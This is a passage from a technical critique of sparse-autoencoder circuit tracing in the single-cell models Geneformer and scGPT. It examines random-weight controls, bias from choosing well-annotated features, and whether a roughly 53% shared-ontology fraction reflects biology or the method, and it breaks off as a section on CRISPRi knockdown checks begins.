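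Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the same TopK design as Kendiukhov, also with 32 active features, but with much larger dictionaries. For comparison, they replaced the models' weights with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They also tested the models as they were before training.

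To score each feature, a language model described it from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. This similarity didn't hold at the smallest size, where the random models did worse. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance.

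Heap and colleagues suggest that some of the structure is already in the input. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} .$$

The directions change, but $\mathbf{z}$ is as sparse as before, so an SAE may still recover it. Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

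Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something extra in trained models.

Other measures separate trained from random models better. In an appendix, *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs from a trained Pythia-1B with SAEs from a randomly initialised one. The trained model's SAEs did significantly better on most tests that use human-labelled categories, only slightly better on automated descriptions, and worse on a test of whether removing the features for one category leaves the others intact. Simple classifiers reached 84% accuracy on the random model's raw activations, compared with 94% on the trained model's,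 so a high score can come mostly from the input.

A related control keeps the trained model but randomises parts of the SAE, to test whether the learned directions matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from random starting points. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions and 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting labelled properties from a few features. Their dictionaries were 32 times as wide as the model's activations, compared with four times in Kendiukhov's SAEs. A larger random dictionary is more likely to contain a useful direction by chance, so partly random SAEs might not match trained ones as closely in Geneformer.

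Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it found nearly all the features when they were equally common. TopK's results are somewhat reassuring for Kendiukhov's SAEs, but explaining 81.7% of the variance in Geneformer's activations does not guarantee that those SAEs found the features Geneformer uses.

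### Untrained controls in biological models

The clearest control in a biological model comes from Simon and Zou, who randomised the weights of the protein model ESM-2 and found that its matches to Swiss-Prot concepts disappeared. This is good evidence that ESM-2's matches depend on training, but weaker evidence about Geneformer, because the labels work differently. An amino acid occurs all over a protein, so a feature that only responds to one amino acid can't identify a binding site. In Geneformer each token is a gene, and the databases are lists of genes, so a feature that responds to the right few genes can match a label.

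An untrained Geneformer could produce such features because attention mixes vectors from the whole cell into every position, even with random weights. A feature could therefore fire at every position in dividing cells and in no other cells. The genes with the highest average activation would be those that appear in the input only when a cell is dividing, so the enrichment test would give the feature a cell-cycle label. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the same signal would also reach later layers. Switching off the feature could then weaken later features with the same label, creating an edge with shared terms.

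It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter, because no study seems to have reported the shared-ontology fraction for an untrained Geneformer or scGPT. The abstract of *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* gives a baseline for annotation rates, but that baseline uses raw activations from the trained model. An untrained-model control would need its own SAEs, feature labels and source selection. The computing time looks manageable, since Kendiukhov completed the scGPT tracing in 37 minutes on a laptop and the K562 tracing for Geneformer in 7.5 hours.

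Limited validation is common in the wider field. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that apply interpretability methods in genomics, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used a single method. Most reported only one to three cases in which the output agreed with known biology, typically without disclosing whether other cases had failed.

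Training SAEs directly on expression values would test whether co-expression in the counts is enough to produce the result without a transformer. The input would be one vector per cell, with a value for each gene, and the genes with the largest weights in a feature's direction would form its gene list. There would be no later layers to trace, so features would have to be linked in another way, for example by pairing each feature with those whose activations correlate most strongly with its own across cells. The number of partners per feature and the sizes of the term sets should match those in Geneformer. If these pairs also shared terms about half the time, tracing edges through Geneformer would add nothing to this particular score.

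## Choosing features because they are well annotated

The published shared-ontology fractions, from 50.9% to 68.5%, all come from source features that Kendiukhov selected for having many or strong terms. A source with more terms has more ways to match its targets, so this selection would raise the fraction even if the edges had nothing to do with biology. The journal version gives the selection formula and the results of a retest with randomly drawn sources. We can use these to estimate roughly how much of Geneformer's 52.4% is due to the selection.

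### The selection score

In each source layer, Kendiukhov scored the features and kept the 30 with the highest scores:

$$\text{score} = 10\,n_{\text{databases}} + n_{\text{terms}} - \log_{10} p_{\min} .$$

Here $n_{\text{databases}}$ is the number of databases (out of five) in which the feature has a significant term, $n_{\text{terms}}$ is its total number of terms, and $p_{\min}$ is its smallest p-value. The preprint describes the score slightly differently, as the number of significant terms weighted by $-\log_{10} p$, which would also favour features with many terms.

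The databases can add at most 50 points. The p-value can't add much more than that in practice, since even a list whose 20 genes all belong to one 200-gene term gets only about 40 points. The number of terms has no such ceiling. Four invented features show the effect:

| Feature | Databases | Terms | Smallest p-value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary annotated feature | 2 | 8 | $10^{-6}$ | 34 |
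| All 20 genes belong to one process | 1 | 3 | $10^{-40}$ | 53 |
| A loose match to many processes | 3 | 60 | $10^{-8}$ | 98 |
| A very long term set | 4 | 142 | $10^{-12}$ | 194 |

The feature whose 20 genes all belong to one process is the cleanest match in the table, but its score is just over half that of the feature that loosely matches 60 terms.

The selected features have far more than the usual eight or so terms. Kendiukhov's preprint gives the number of shared terms for 14 of the edges in its tables of example circuits, and 13 of those edges have at least 113. The other has 73, and the examples from the multi-tissue SAEs have 65 to 75. Term sets of 113 or more are rare. According to Kendiukhov's atlas, layer 0 has 2,702 annotated features and only 23,959 matches. Each annotated feature has at least one match, so at most 189 of them can have 113 or more.

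These edges are showcase examples, so the average source probably has fewer terms, though the article does not give that average. The 30 sources from layer 0 are the top 1.1% of that layer's annotated features by a score that counts terms, so they must have many more terms than usual.

The score also favors well-studied genes, a bias already present in the labels. Feature 2829, the one with the heavily studied TGFB1, was one of the layer-0 sources and received the full 50 points because it had matches in all five databases. A feature built from little-studied genes had almost no chance of being selected, even if it matched one or two terms.

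### Sources drawn at random

To measure the effect of the selection, Kendiukhov repeated the tracing in K562 cells twice, each time drawing 20 sources at random from the annotated features of layer 0. The last two columns below are calculated as in the previous section.

| Sources | Shared-ontology fraction | Ratio to the 8.5% chance level | Points above chance | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
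| 120 selected, four layers | 52.4% | 6.2 | 43.9 | 0.48 |
| 20 random, layer 0, first draw | 21.5% | 2.5 | 13.0 | 0.14 |
| 20 random, layer 0, second draw | 26.3% | 3.1 | 17.8 | 0.19 |

Kendiukhov concludes that choosing well-annotated features inflates the shared-ontology fraction by a factor of about 2.5. The raw fractions are 2.0 to 2.4 times as high with this selection as without it. The excess over chance is 2.5 to 3.4 times as high, a larger factor because part of each raw fraction is due to chance.

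The random sources still score well above the 8.5% chance level. This is better evidence of a real relationship than the 52.4%, because their term sets are of ordinary size and shuffling does not systematically shorten them. Kendiukhov took the 8.5% from the main experiment, which covers four source layers, and layer-0 features have slightly more terms than features in the other three. A chance level calculated for layer 0 alone might be closer to 9%, which would hardly change the ratios. The article gives no P-value for the random draws.

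Each draw has only 20 sources, so the exact values are uncertain. If the share of matching edges varies between sources with a standard deviation of 25 points, as guessed earlier, the standard error for one draw is $25/\sqrt{20} \approx 5.6$ points, and sampling error could easily explain the 4.8-point gap between the draws. Pooling the 40 sources gives roughly 24%, with an interval from 16% to 32%. That interval excludes both 52.4% and the chance level, so sampling error seems unlikely to explain either the drop or the remaining excess over chance.

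The true interval may be wider because the number of edges varies so much between sources. By the preprint's per-layer count, the largest selected source in layer 0 has 8,028 edges, compared with an average of 2,459. In a draw of 20 sources, one that size could account for about a seventh of the edges.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of layer, since the random sources all come from layer 0 and the selected ones come from layers 0, 5, 11 and 15. It would be better to compare the random sources with selected sources from layer 0 alone. Kendiukhov traced 20 such selected features with 200 cells to test the edges' stability, but the article does not report their shared-ontology fraction. The effect of selection is larger than the table suggests if that fraction is above 52.4%, and smaller if it is below.

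Drawing only from annotated features does not itself raise the shared-ontology fraction, because edges from sources without terms are excluded from it anyway. But the article calls the pool "annotation-qualified" without defining the phrase. If a feature needed more than one significant term to qualify, even the random sources have more terms than the average annotated feature, and 21.5% and 26.3% are too high.

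The restriction strongly affects claims about the whole model. In layer 0, 58.6% of features have a term, and in the preprint's main experiment about 60% of edges led to a target with one. If these rates apply to randomly drawn features, about 35% of edges have terms at both ends. If 24% of those edges share a term, about 8% of all edges do, compared with 31.7% in the preprint's counts for the selected sources.

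The journal version says it gives a selection-free estimate for every headline figure, but it reports random draws only for Geneformer on K562 cells. The 50.9% for scGPT and the two fractions near 68% for the multi-tissue SAEs have no such estimate. Selection probably inflates them too, by amounts that may differ between experiments.

### What the selection left unchanged

Kendiukhov reports that choosing the sources at random did not change the edge count, the coverage of target features, the average effect size or the balance of signs (the share of edges in which switching off the source weakens the target, 80.1% in the main experiment). The article gives no figures for this comparison. The edge count must be per source, since 20 sources can hardly have as many edges as 120.

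The claim is plausible because none of these quantities depends on the databases. A feature's list of terms has no direct effect on how many later features change when it is switched off. Kendiukhov's exhaustive study of layer 5 offers some support. The average source feature it traced had 171 edges to layer 6 and 63 to layer 17, compared with 191 and 62 for the preprint's annotation-selected sources in layer 5. The studies used different numbers of cells (20 and 200), so the close agreement is partly luck, but there is no sign that well-annotated features have several times as many edges as others.

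The selection therefore affects some of the circuit study's results far more than others. An average effect size from the 120 selected sources may be a fair estimate for the whole layer, but their shared-ontology fraction is not.

### Whether the shuffle corrects for selection

Comparing 52.4% with the shuffled 8.5% does not remove the effect of selection, because the shuffle gives the selected sources term sets of ordinary size. Kendiukhov calls the permutation null "configuration-preserving" and notes that it keeps the distribution of term-set sizes in each layer, but it does not keep that distribution among the selected sources. In most shuffles, none of the 30 selected sources in layer 0 receives any of the 30 top-scoring sets. Kendiukhov reports no null that matches sources by their number of terms.

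The random draws help show how much this could matter. The earlier formula $S = c + (1-c)\,S_0$ treats a share $c$ of the edges as truly related and lets the rest match at the chance level $S_0$. Solving for the chance level gives

$$S_0 = \frac{S - c}{1 - c} .$$

If the selected sources are no more closely related to their targets than the random ones, $c$ is between 0.14 and 0.19 for them too. Their chance level would then have to be between 41% and 45% to produce a fraction of 52.4%. The ratio to chance would be about 1.2 or 1.3 instead of 6.2.

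A chance level that high is possible, since in the earlier example with 2,000 terms, sources with 150 terms matched unrelated targets 45% of the time. But the figure was only 14% when the terms came in families of four, and real terms do come in families. The selected features may also represent biological processes more clearly. A feature annotated with a single term may have it only because two or three genes ended up on the list by accident, and the selection score removes nearly all such features. Some of the drop from 52.4% could therefore reflect a real difference between the features.

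The most likely explanation is a mixture of both, and the published figures can't separate them. Kendiukhov's exhaustive study does not report a shared-ontology fraction, but its edges could be used to separate the two effects. About 2,190 of the layer-5 source features it traced have terms. One could group these features by their number of terms, calculate the shared-ontology fraction in each group, and do the same for pairs of features that have no edge between them. If the fraction rises with the number of terms equally fast in both kinds of pairs, the rise is explained by features having more terms to share. If it rises faster for connected pairs, well-annotated features do have more closely related targets.

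### Tracing every feature in one layer

Kendiukhov carried out the exhaustive study to remove the selection. It covers all 4,065 layer-5 features that were active at 0.1% or more of gene positions, and measures the effects of each on layers 6, 11 and 17. Kendiukhov puts the most stress on the result for hubs, the features with the most edges. Eight of the 20 largest hubs had no term from any database, including the third largest, which has 1,951 edges.

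Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the earlier selection missed features central to the model's computation, and concludes that the layer's circuit is "dominated by unannotated hub features". But 46.2% of all the traced features had no term, so a random group of 20 would include about nine without one, and anything from 5 to 13 would be unremarkable. Eight of the 20 hubs lacked a term, slightly fewer than expected. About 14 would have to lack one for the hubs to be unusually rich in unannotated features.

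According to the study's own analysis, the annotated share among the top 20 and the top 100 hubs does not significantly exceed the overall rate, and annotation is "not predictive of computational centrality". This is the correct reading, and it contradicts the conclusion about dominance. Even this weaker statement needs some care, because 20 features are too few to detect a moderate association. If 40% of a sample of 20 have no term, the true share among similar hubs could be between about 20% and 60%.

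A feature can also have many edges without being important to the model. An edge records a consistent change, which can be tiny, so a feature that slightly changes 2,000 later features may affect the final prediction less than one that strongly changes 50. Measuring importance would require switching off each hub and recording how much worse Geneformer predicts hidden genes.

Which hubs count as annotated also depends on the labelling method. For this study, Kendiukhov compared each feature's direction with the model's gene vectors, took the 50 closest genes and tested them against three databases. The atlas used the 20 genes with the highest average activation and five databases. The annotation rates for layer 5 are similar, at 53.8% and 52.1%, but individual features may well have a term under one method and none under the other. Having a term also doesn't guarantee that a feature is well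 understood. The fifth-largest hub is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", although the cells are leukaemia cells with no reported infection. Presumably it matched because the database entry includes human genes involved in the response to the virus.

The study also exaggerates the contrast with the earlier tracing in another comparison. It reports an average of 343 edges per feature for the exhaustive tracing and 1,737 for the selective one. The second average divides 52,116 edges by 30 features, but those edges came from 120 features across four layers. The layer-by-layer averages above are a fairer comparison, and they show no fivefold gap.

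### The case for unbiased sampling

Kendiukhov's argument against selecting features by annotation requires only that there be many unannotated features, and layer 5 has nearly 1,900. If they are the sources of as many edges on average as other features, they account for about 640,000 of the 1.39 million edges. A study that traces only annotated sources misses these edges, however many cells it uses.

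Kendiukhov compares the problem to study bias in protein networks, where well-known proteins seem to have more partners partly because researchers have looked for more of them. In the journal version, Kendiukhov adds that the selected features concentrate in housekeeping biology, such as the cell cycle, DNA damage, RNA processing and mitochondrial respiration, and partly attributes a failed test on T cells to this. The article recommends that any study using annotation-selected features also report a baseline from randomly chosen features.

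Selecting well-annotated features makes circuits interpretable, as Kendiukhov wrote in the preprint, because an edge between two unlabelled features means little to a biologist. Starting with the best-labelled features is also a sensible way to find examples worth a closer look. The problem is that Kendiukhov used the same sample to estimate a rate for the whole model. Kendiukhov warned in the limitations section that the results might not hold for weakly annotated features, but still called the 53% figure a "universal constant" in the discussion.

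The journal version suggests that future work could choose features whose top genes overlap with a list of interest, such as the genes for a disease. This would avoid counting terms, but a disease list also contains mostly well-studied genes. Sources chosen this way would need their own random baseline before anyone could interpret their shared-ontology fraction.

Random sampling need not take more computing time per source than selection does. The main K562 experiment took 7.5 hours for 120 sources, or just under four minutes each. If the standard deviation between sources is 25 points, as assumed, about 270 randomly drawn sources would reduce the margin of error to three points. At the same speed, that would take around 17 hours on a laptop, slightly less than the 17.7 hours Kendiukhov spent tracing layer 5 exhaustively.

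## A figure that stays the same across models and cell types

In the preprint, Kendiukhov treated the match between Geneformer and scGPT as evidence about biology, arguing that it probably reflects the organisation of biological knowledge and not the computation of either model. Written out in full, with two premises that Kendiukhov leaves unstated, the argument is:

1. Geneformer and scGPT differ in architecture, training objective and training data.
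2. In both models, about 53% of labelled edges share a term.
3. If very different systems yield the same value, the value comes from something they have in common.
4. What these two models have in common is biology.
5. Therefore, the 53% is a fact about biology.

Arguments of this form can be very strong. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) from the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and other phenomena. The estimates agreed, and the methods had so little in common that no single error could plausibly have affected them all. The same reasoning has some force here. Geneformer receives a ranking of genes and scGPT receives their expression values, so a quirk of the ranking can't be the reason scGPT also scores about 50%.

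But Perrin's methods were largely independent, whereas Kendiukhov measured both models with the same procedure. Physical theory also implied that there was a single number for Perrin to find, while no theory predicted that every model should have the same shared-ontology fraction, let alone 53%.

### How close the match is

The models differ less than the preprint suggests. Both are transformers that learn by predicting missing parts of their input, although Kendiukhov lists their training objectives among the differences. Their training data may also overlap, since both datasets come from public collections of human cells.

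The gap between the two models' figures has also grown, from 0.1 percentage points in the preprint to 1.5 in the published version (52.4% and 50.9%). If the share of matching edges varies between sources by 25 points, as assumed earlier, the difference between the models has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true values could easily be five points apart. Even if the true values were identical, the measured ones would fall within 0.1 points of each other only about 2% of the time, so the preprint's near-perfect match was mostly luck, whichever explanation of the 53% is right.

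Looser matches can easily occur by chance. If four experiments gave figures scattered at random between 20% and 80%, there would be a 27% chance that at least two of them lay within 1.5 points of each other. By coincidence, Geneformer's annotation rate (the share of its features with any term at all) is 52.4%, the same as its published shared-ontology fraction.

### What changed between the four conditions

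Kendiukhov ran the tracing under four conditions:

| Model | SAEs trained on | Cells traced | Layers with SAEs | Sources | Edges | Shared-ontology fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | K562 | K562 | 18 | 120 | 52,116 | 52.4% |
| Geneformer | K562 and Tabula Sapiens | K562 | 4 | 90 | 8,298 | 68.5% |
| Geneformer | K562 and Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 4 | 90 | 5,098 | 68.1% |
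| scGPT | Tabula Sapiens | Tabula Sapiens | 12 | 90 | 31,380 | 50.9% |

The two conditions near 50% differ in the model, the SAEs' training data and the traced cells all at once. A figure can stay the same through three changes because none of them matters, or because their effects cancel out. Comparing the conditions in pairs shows which is more likely:

| Compared conditions | Model | SAE training data | Traced cells | Gap |
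|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer with K562 SAEs and K562 cells; scGPT | different | different | different | 1.5 points |
| Geneformer with multi-tissue SAEs and Tabula Sapiens cells; scGPT | different | half the same | same source | 17.2 points |
| Geneformer on K562 cells, K562 SAEs or multi-tissue SAEs | same | half the same | same | 16.1 points |
| Geneformer with multi-tissue SAEs, K562 or Tabula Sapiens cells | same | same | different | 0.4 points |

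The 17.2-point gap comes from the study's fairest comparison of the two models, because both process Tabula Sapiens cells and both sets of SAEs learned from Tabula Sapiens data. This gap contradicts the claim that the fraction does not vary with architecture, which relies on the least closely matched comparison.

Even the better-matched comparison has confounders. Geneformer's multi-tissue SAEs were trained partly on K562 cells, and because they cover only four layers, their edges span at least five layers. With the K562 SAEs and with scGPT, an edge can lead to the next layer. Kendiukhov acknowledges that tracing scGPT on K562 cells would separate the effects better, but neither version of the study includes that condition. Kendiukhov could remove the difference in layer spacing without running Geneformer again, by recalculating the 52.4% using only edges between the layers that the multi-tissue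 SAEs cover.

### Two matches with opposite explanations

Kendiukhov explained the match between 68.5% and 68.1% differently. Those two conditions use the same model and SAEs, and only the cells differ. In the preprint, Kendiukhov concluded that the fraction is a property of the SAE's dictionary, "the lens through which we view the model", and does not depend on the input cells.

This conclusion has better support, because the same model on the same K562 cells gives 52.4% with one set of SAEs and 68.5% with another. But it undermines the conclusion about biology. A fraction that moves by 16 points when the dictionary changes isn't a "universal constant", and if the dictionary determines it, a match between two models with different dictionaries needs another explanation, such as coincidence or the shared scoring. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kendiukhov also lists the 53% among properties that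 probably reflect how transformers in general process biological data. The study's design can't separate the effects of the organisation of biology, the dictionary and the transformer.

The small effect of changing the cells is also not very surprising, because a feature's term set comes from a gene list that belongs to the dictionary and so presumably stays the same whichever cells Kendiukhov uses for tracing. The chance level is 23.4% in both conditions, as one would expect if the term sets were identical. Only the edges can change, and many did, since the total fell from 8,298 to 5,098. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many edges the two conditions share. In a related test in the journal version, the graphs for B cells, CD4+ T cells and macrophages had pairwise Jaccard overlaps of only 0.18 to 0.26.

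If the edges differ that much between K562 and Tabula Sapiens cells too, the fraction could be stable for two reasons. The new edges may connect related features as often as the old ones did, or well-annotated sources may share terms with so much of the dictionary that it hardly matters which features an edge connects. The comparison with unconnected pairs, described earlier, would help decide between these explanations.

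The journal version drops the "universal constant" and the claim that the match reveals how biological knowledge is organised. It reports shared-ontology fractions from 50.9% to 68.5%, with chance levels and a random-source retest, and Kendiukhov concludes that the rates are weaker than a purely biological interpretation would predict. The title still refers to "biological coherence" and "cross-model convergence". Kendiukhov also still calls the predominance of weakening edges an invariant, which is true only in the sense that their share is always above half. That share ranges from 65.5% to 89.4%, a wider spread than that of the shared-ontology fractions.

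### What else the models had in common

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that the models have only biology in common, because Kendiukhov also used the same type of SAE, gene-list length, databases, selection rule, edge thresholds and any-shared-term rule for both models.

The selection of sources seems especially likely to have made the figures similar. In Kendiukhov's atlas, 52.4% of Geneformer's features have ontology terms, compared with 31.0% of scGPT's, but selecting the best-annotated features in each layer removes much of that difference. In the preprint's example circuits, edges from Geneformer's K562 experiment share at most 142 terms, and the scGPT edges with a stated count share between 141 and 161. Both models therefore have some selected sources with at least 140 terms.

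Sources like these could produce similar fractions in almost any model. In the earlier example with 2,000 equally common terms, the rate of chance matches depends only on how many terms the sources and targets have. If selection gives sources about 150 terms in both models, and targets have about 8, unrelated features match 45% of the time in both. Real terms are not equally common, so this doesn't prove that selection caused the similar fractions, but it shows that they can arise without any shared biology.

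Kendiukhov's explanation in the preprint also involves the databases, since it attributes the sharing of terms by about half of interacting features to "the hierarchical structure" of the Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and STRING. Curators built that hierarchy, so it reflects partly real biology and partly their decisions about how finely to divide each process and which broader terms to place above it. If the hierarchy produces the 53%, the figure depends at least partly on how the databases are organized.

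The atlas contains a similar argument about groups of features that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov found 6 to 12 such groups per layer in Geneformer and 5 to 7 in scGPT, and concluded that biology determines their number more than the model does. However, the number also depends on the resolution setting of the Leiden algorithm, which finds the groups. Kendiukhov set it to 1.0 for Geneformer and apparently used the same analysis for scGPT. One would want to check whether the numbers still agree at resolutions of 0.5 and 2 before crediting biology.

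### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what researchers say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. The match between Geneformer and scGPT is at best evidence of reliability. Repeating the same procedure can't establish "biological coherence", which is a claim about validity.

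The journal version contains other evidence of reliability. When Kendiukhov traced the same 20 sources with 50, 100 and 200 cells, the effect sizes of edges found in both runs of a pair had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. These figures probably overstate reliability, because the runs used the same ordering of cells, so the 50 cells were presumably among the 200, and edges that appeared in only one run did not count. Still, the effect sizes seem fairly stable. Kendiukhov contrasts this stability with the edges' very weak agreement with experiments on real cells, and so recognises that reproducible edges aren't necessarily biologically accurate.

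Bayes' rule shows why stability doesn't help here. Let $B$ be the hypothesis that the fraction reflects biology and $M$ the hypothesis that it reflects the method. After observing a match, the odds are

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{match})}{P(M \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid B)}{P(\text{match} \mid M)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(M)} .$$

Two models of human cells should match if biology fixes the value, but two models measured in the same way should also match if the databases, selection rule and scoring fix it. If both hypotheses make a match 60% likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a match doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would more matches of the same type.

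The 68.5% figure is more informative. Suppose a 16-point jump when the SAEs change has a 5% chance if the percentage is a universal constant, and a 40% chance if the method determines it. Observing the jump then multiplies the odds in favour of the method by eight. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice would also favour the method. The jump is compatible with a weaker biological hypothesis, in which connected features tend to be related but the percentage depends on the dictionary, though 53% would then have no special meaning.

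### Agreement between models at finer levels

Two models can have the same percentage even if they have little else in common. Schuster's study allows a closer comparison because it tests Geneformer and multiDGD, the small generative model, on the same bone marrow cells. Schuster found 2,499 Gene Ontology terms among the features of multiDGD's SAE, and found all of those terms plus 97 others among Geneformer's.

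Complete overlap was close to inevitable. Schuster tested each term against 7,073 active Geneformer features and counted a p-value below 0.01 as a match. If the features had nothing to do with biology and the tests worked as intended, a term would still match about 71 of them by chance. Even if the rate of chance matches were twenty times lower, a term would have a 97% chance of matching at least one feature.

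Schuster also compared how often each term appears in the two models. Across terms, the counts had a rank correlation of 0.46 and a Pearson correlation of 0.43. Part of this agreement may arise because some terms are easier to detect than others in any gene list. The models' five most common terms have only "structural constituent of ribosome" in common. Three of multiDGD's five concern immunity, while most of Geneformer's concern making proteins or processing RNA.

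The finest comparison pairs individual features. Schuster calculated the Jaccard overlap of the Gene Ontology terms for every possible pair of one multiDGD feature and one Geneformer feature. The Hungarian algorithm then found the best one-to-one matching, meaning the set of pairs with the highest total overlap. It considers all the pairs together, as an invented example with two features per model shows:

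| | Geneformer feature X | Geneformer feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| multiDGD feature A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| multiDGD feature B | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The algorithm matches A with Y and B with X, for an average of 0.5. Taking the best pair first would match A with X and leave B with Y, for an average of 0.35.

In Schuster's data, the average overlap of the matched pairs was only 0.16. (The appendix calls this a distance, but defines 1 as perfect similarity.) Two features with 50 terms each would have an overlap of about 0.16 if they shared 14 of them. The value is low partly because the sets differ in size. Features average 95.5 terms in multiDGD and 48.7 in Geneformer, and a pair with those sizes could have an overlap of at most 0.51. But the algorithm searches for the best matches, so even unrelated features would score above zero, and Schuster doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance.

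In Schuster's interpretation, the models may share a broad structure while their individual features serve quite different purposes. If the study had reported only which terms appear, the two models would have looked almost identical.

Geneformer and scGPT also have similar shared-ontology fractions, but their effect sizes for individual gene pairs are only weakly correlated. Across the 33,301 pairs that appear in both models' circuits, the journal version reports a correlation of 0.10, so one model's effects explain about 1% of the variance in the other's. The effects have the same sign in 66.3% of pairs, but some agreement is expected by chance because most effects are negative in both models. If 80% to 89% of Geneformer's effects and 65.5% of scGPT's are negative, as they are for edges, unrelated effects would agree in sign about 59% to 62% of the time, which is only slightly less than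 observed.

### The 1,142 category pairs

Kendiukhov's best evidence that the models learned something in common is the set of specific connections they share. Each edge with Gene Ontology process labels at both ends gives an ordered pair, such as "DNA damage response → DNA-templated DNA replication". Geneformer's three conditions together produced 13,698 different pairs, and scGPT produced 3,511. The models had 1,142 pairs in common, 10.6 times the 107.3 expected by chance, the average over 1,000 shuffles of the labels.

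The graphs of scGPT and Geneformer share 1,142 pairs. This is more convincing than two similar percentages, because a long list of specific pairs is much less likely to match by chance. The shared pairs are 33% of scGPT's total and 8% of Geneformer's, so most of each model's pairs are absent from the other's graph. Kendiukhov calls the shared pairs "architecture-invariant", which is a strong description when only two models were compared and both are transformers.

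The 10.6 figure depends on what the shuffle preserves, which neither version of the study describes in detail. If many sources have the same labels in both models, and certain labels are often targets in both, the models will share many pairs without having learned any particular connection. The first condition is likely because scGPT had only 90 sources and the same rule chose well-annotated features in both models. Kendiukhov says these features are concentrated in housekeeping processes.

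To see how large this effect could be, suppose that 40 labels occur as sources in both models, and that each leads to 60 target labels in scGPT and 90 in Geneformer, drawn at random from the same 300 common labels. Each source label would then have $60 \times 90 / 300 = 18$ targets in common on average, which makes 720 shared pairs by chance. The observed 1,142 would be only 1.6 times that number. The assumed label counts are invented but compatible with the published totals. A better null would keep the frequency of each label as a source and as a target in each model, and shuffle only which source goes with which target.

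Some of the shared pairs also give little information about how one process affects another. One of Kendiukhov's examples is "cholesterol biosynthetic process → sterol biosynthetic process". Cholesterol is a sterol, so the target is just a broader category that includes the source. Such a pair can appear whenever a model carries information about the same genes from an early layer to a later one. It would be useful to know how many of the 1,142 pairs remain after removing those in which one term is above the other in the Gene Ontology.

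Kendiukhov calls 303 of the shared pairs (26.5%) "high-confidence" because their mean effect size is above 1 in both models. But 65.2% of scGPT's edges have an effect size above 1, as do about 38% of Geneformer's across its three conditions. If effect sizes in the two models were unrelated, about 25% of pairs would exceed 1 in both. This comparison is rough because it uses single edges instead of averages for each pair, but it gives little reason to trust the 303 pairs more than the rest.

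Co-expression in the training cells is the most plausible explanation for the remaining excess. That would be a real similarity in what the models learned, but it wouldn't show that either model had learned how one process controls another.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Separating biology from method requires changing the scoring while keeping the model fixed. The figure should hardly change if it reflects biology, but it should change with the scoring choices if the method produced it.

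| Change | If biology fixes the fraction | If the method fixes it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one database at a time, or only narrow terms | stays near 50% | changes with the number of terms per feature | none published |
| Use 10 or 50 genes per feature instead of 20 | little change | rises as term sets grow | none published |
| Train the SAEs on other cells | little change | may change a lot | 52.4% rose to 68.5% in Geneformer |
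| Draw the sources at random | little change | falls | 52.4% fell to 21.5% and 26.3% in Geneformer |

Both of the published results count against a constant, though the random sources came from one layer and the multi-tissue SAEs cover fewer layers.

Changing the databases and gene lists would need no new tracing, because the edges would stay the same. List length could have a large effect. In the example with 2,000 terms, doubling the terms at both ends, from 150 and 8 to 300 and 16, would raise the chance of a match between unrelated features from 45% to 91%. Using only narrow terms would test Kendiukhov's explanation that the hierarchy produces the 53%. If that explanation is right, the fraction should fall sharply without the broad terms.

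These tests challenge the idea that the fraction is constant, but the weaker claim that connected features are biologically related could still hold. If it does, connected features should share terms more often than comparable unconnected ones with every database and list length, even as the percentages change. Calculating the fraction for both groups after each change would show whether this difference persists.

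Kendiukhov's exhaustive study of layer 5 changed the list length, the databases and the choice of sources at once. Even if Kendiukhov calculated a shared-ontology fraction from it, it would be difficult to attribute a difference from 52.4% to any one of these changes.

The most useful test of the agreement between the models would be to trace randomly drawn sources in scGPT as well. Tracing 90 selected sources took 37 minutes, so 90 random ones should take about as long. If scGPT's fraction also fell to around 24%, the models would still agree without the selection rule, although the shared databases could still explain the agreement. If it came out at 40%, or at its chance level of about 12%, that would suggest the selection produced the match near 53%. With 90 scGPT sources and the 40 random Geneformer sources already traced, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine points,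 small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

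## Checks against regulation and perturbation data

Co-expression could account for much of the agreement between features and ontology terms, and more database comparisons can't show whether the models learned anything beyond it. Experiments that turn down one gene and record which others change are a more independent check. If Geneformer has learned which genes control which, its features and edges should help predict those changes.

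### Knocking down transcription factors

Kendiukhov's atlas includes a test with CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene without cutting its DNA. From a large published screen of K562 cells, Kendiukhov took 100 knocked-down genes, including 48 transcription factors with target genes listed in TRRUST. The test had three steps:

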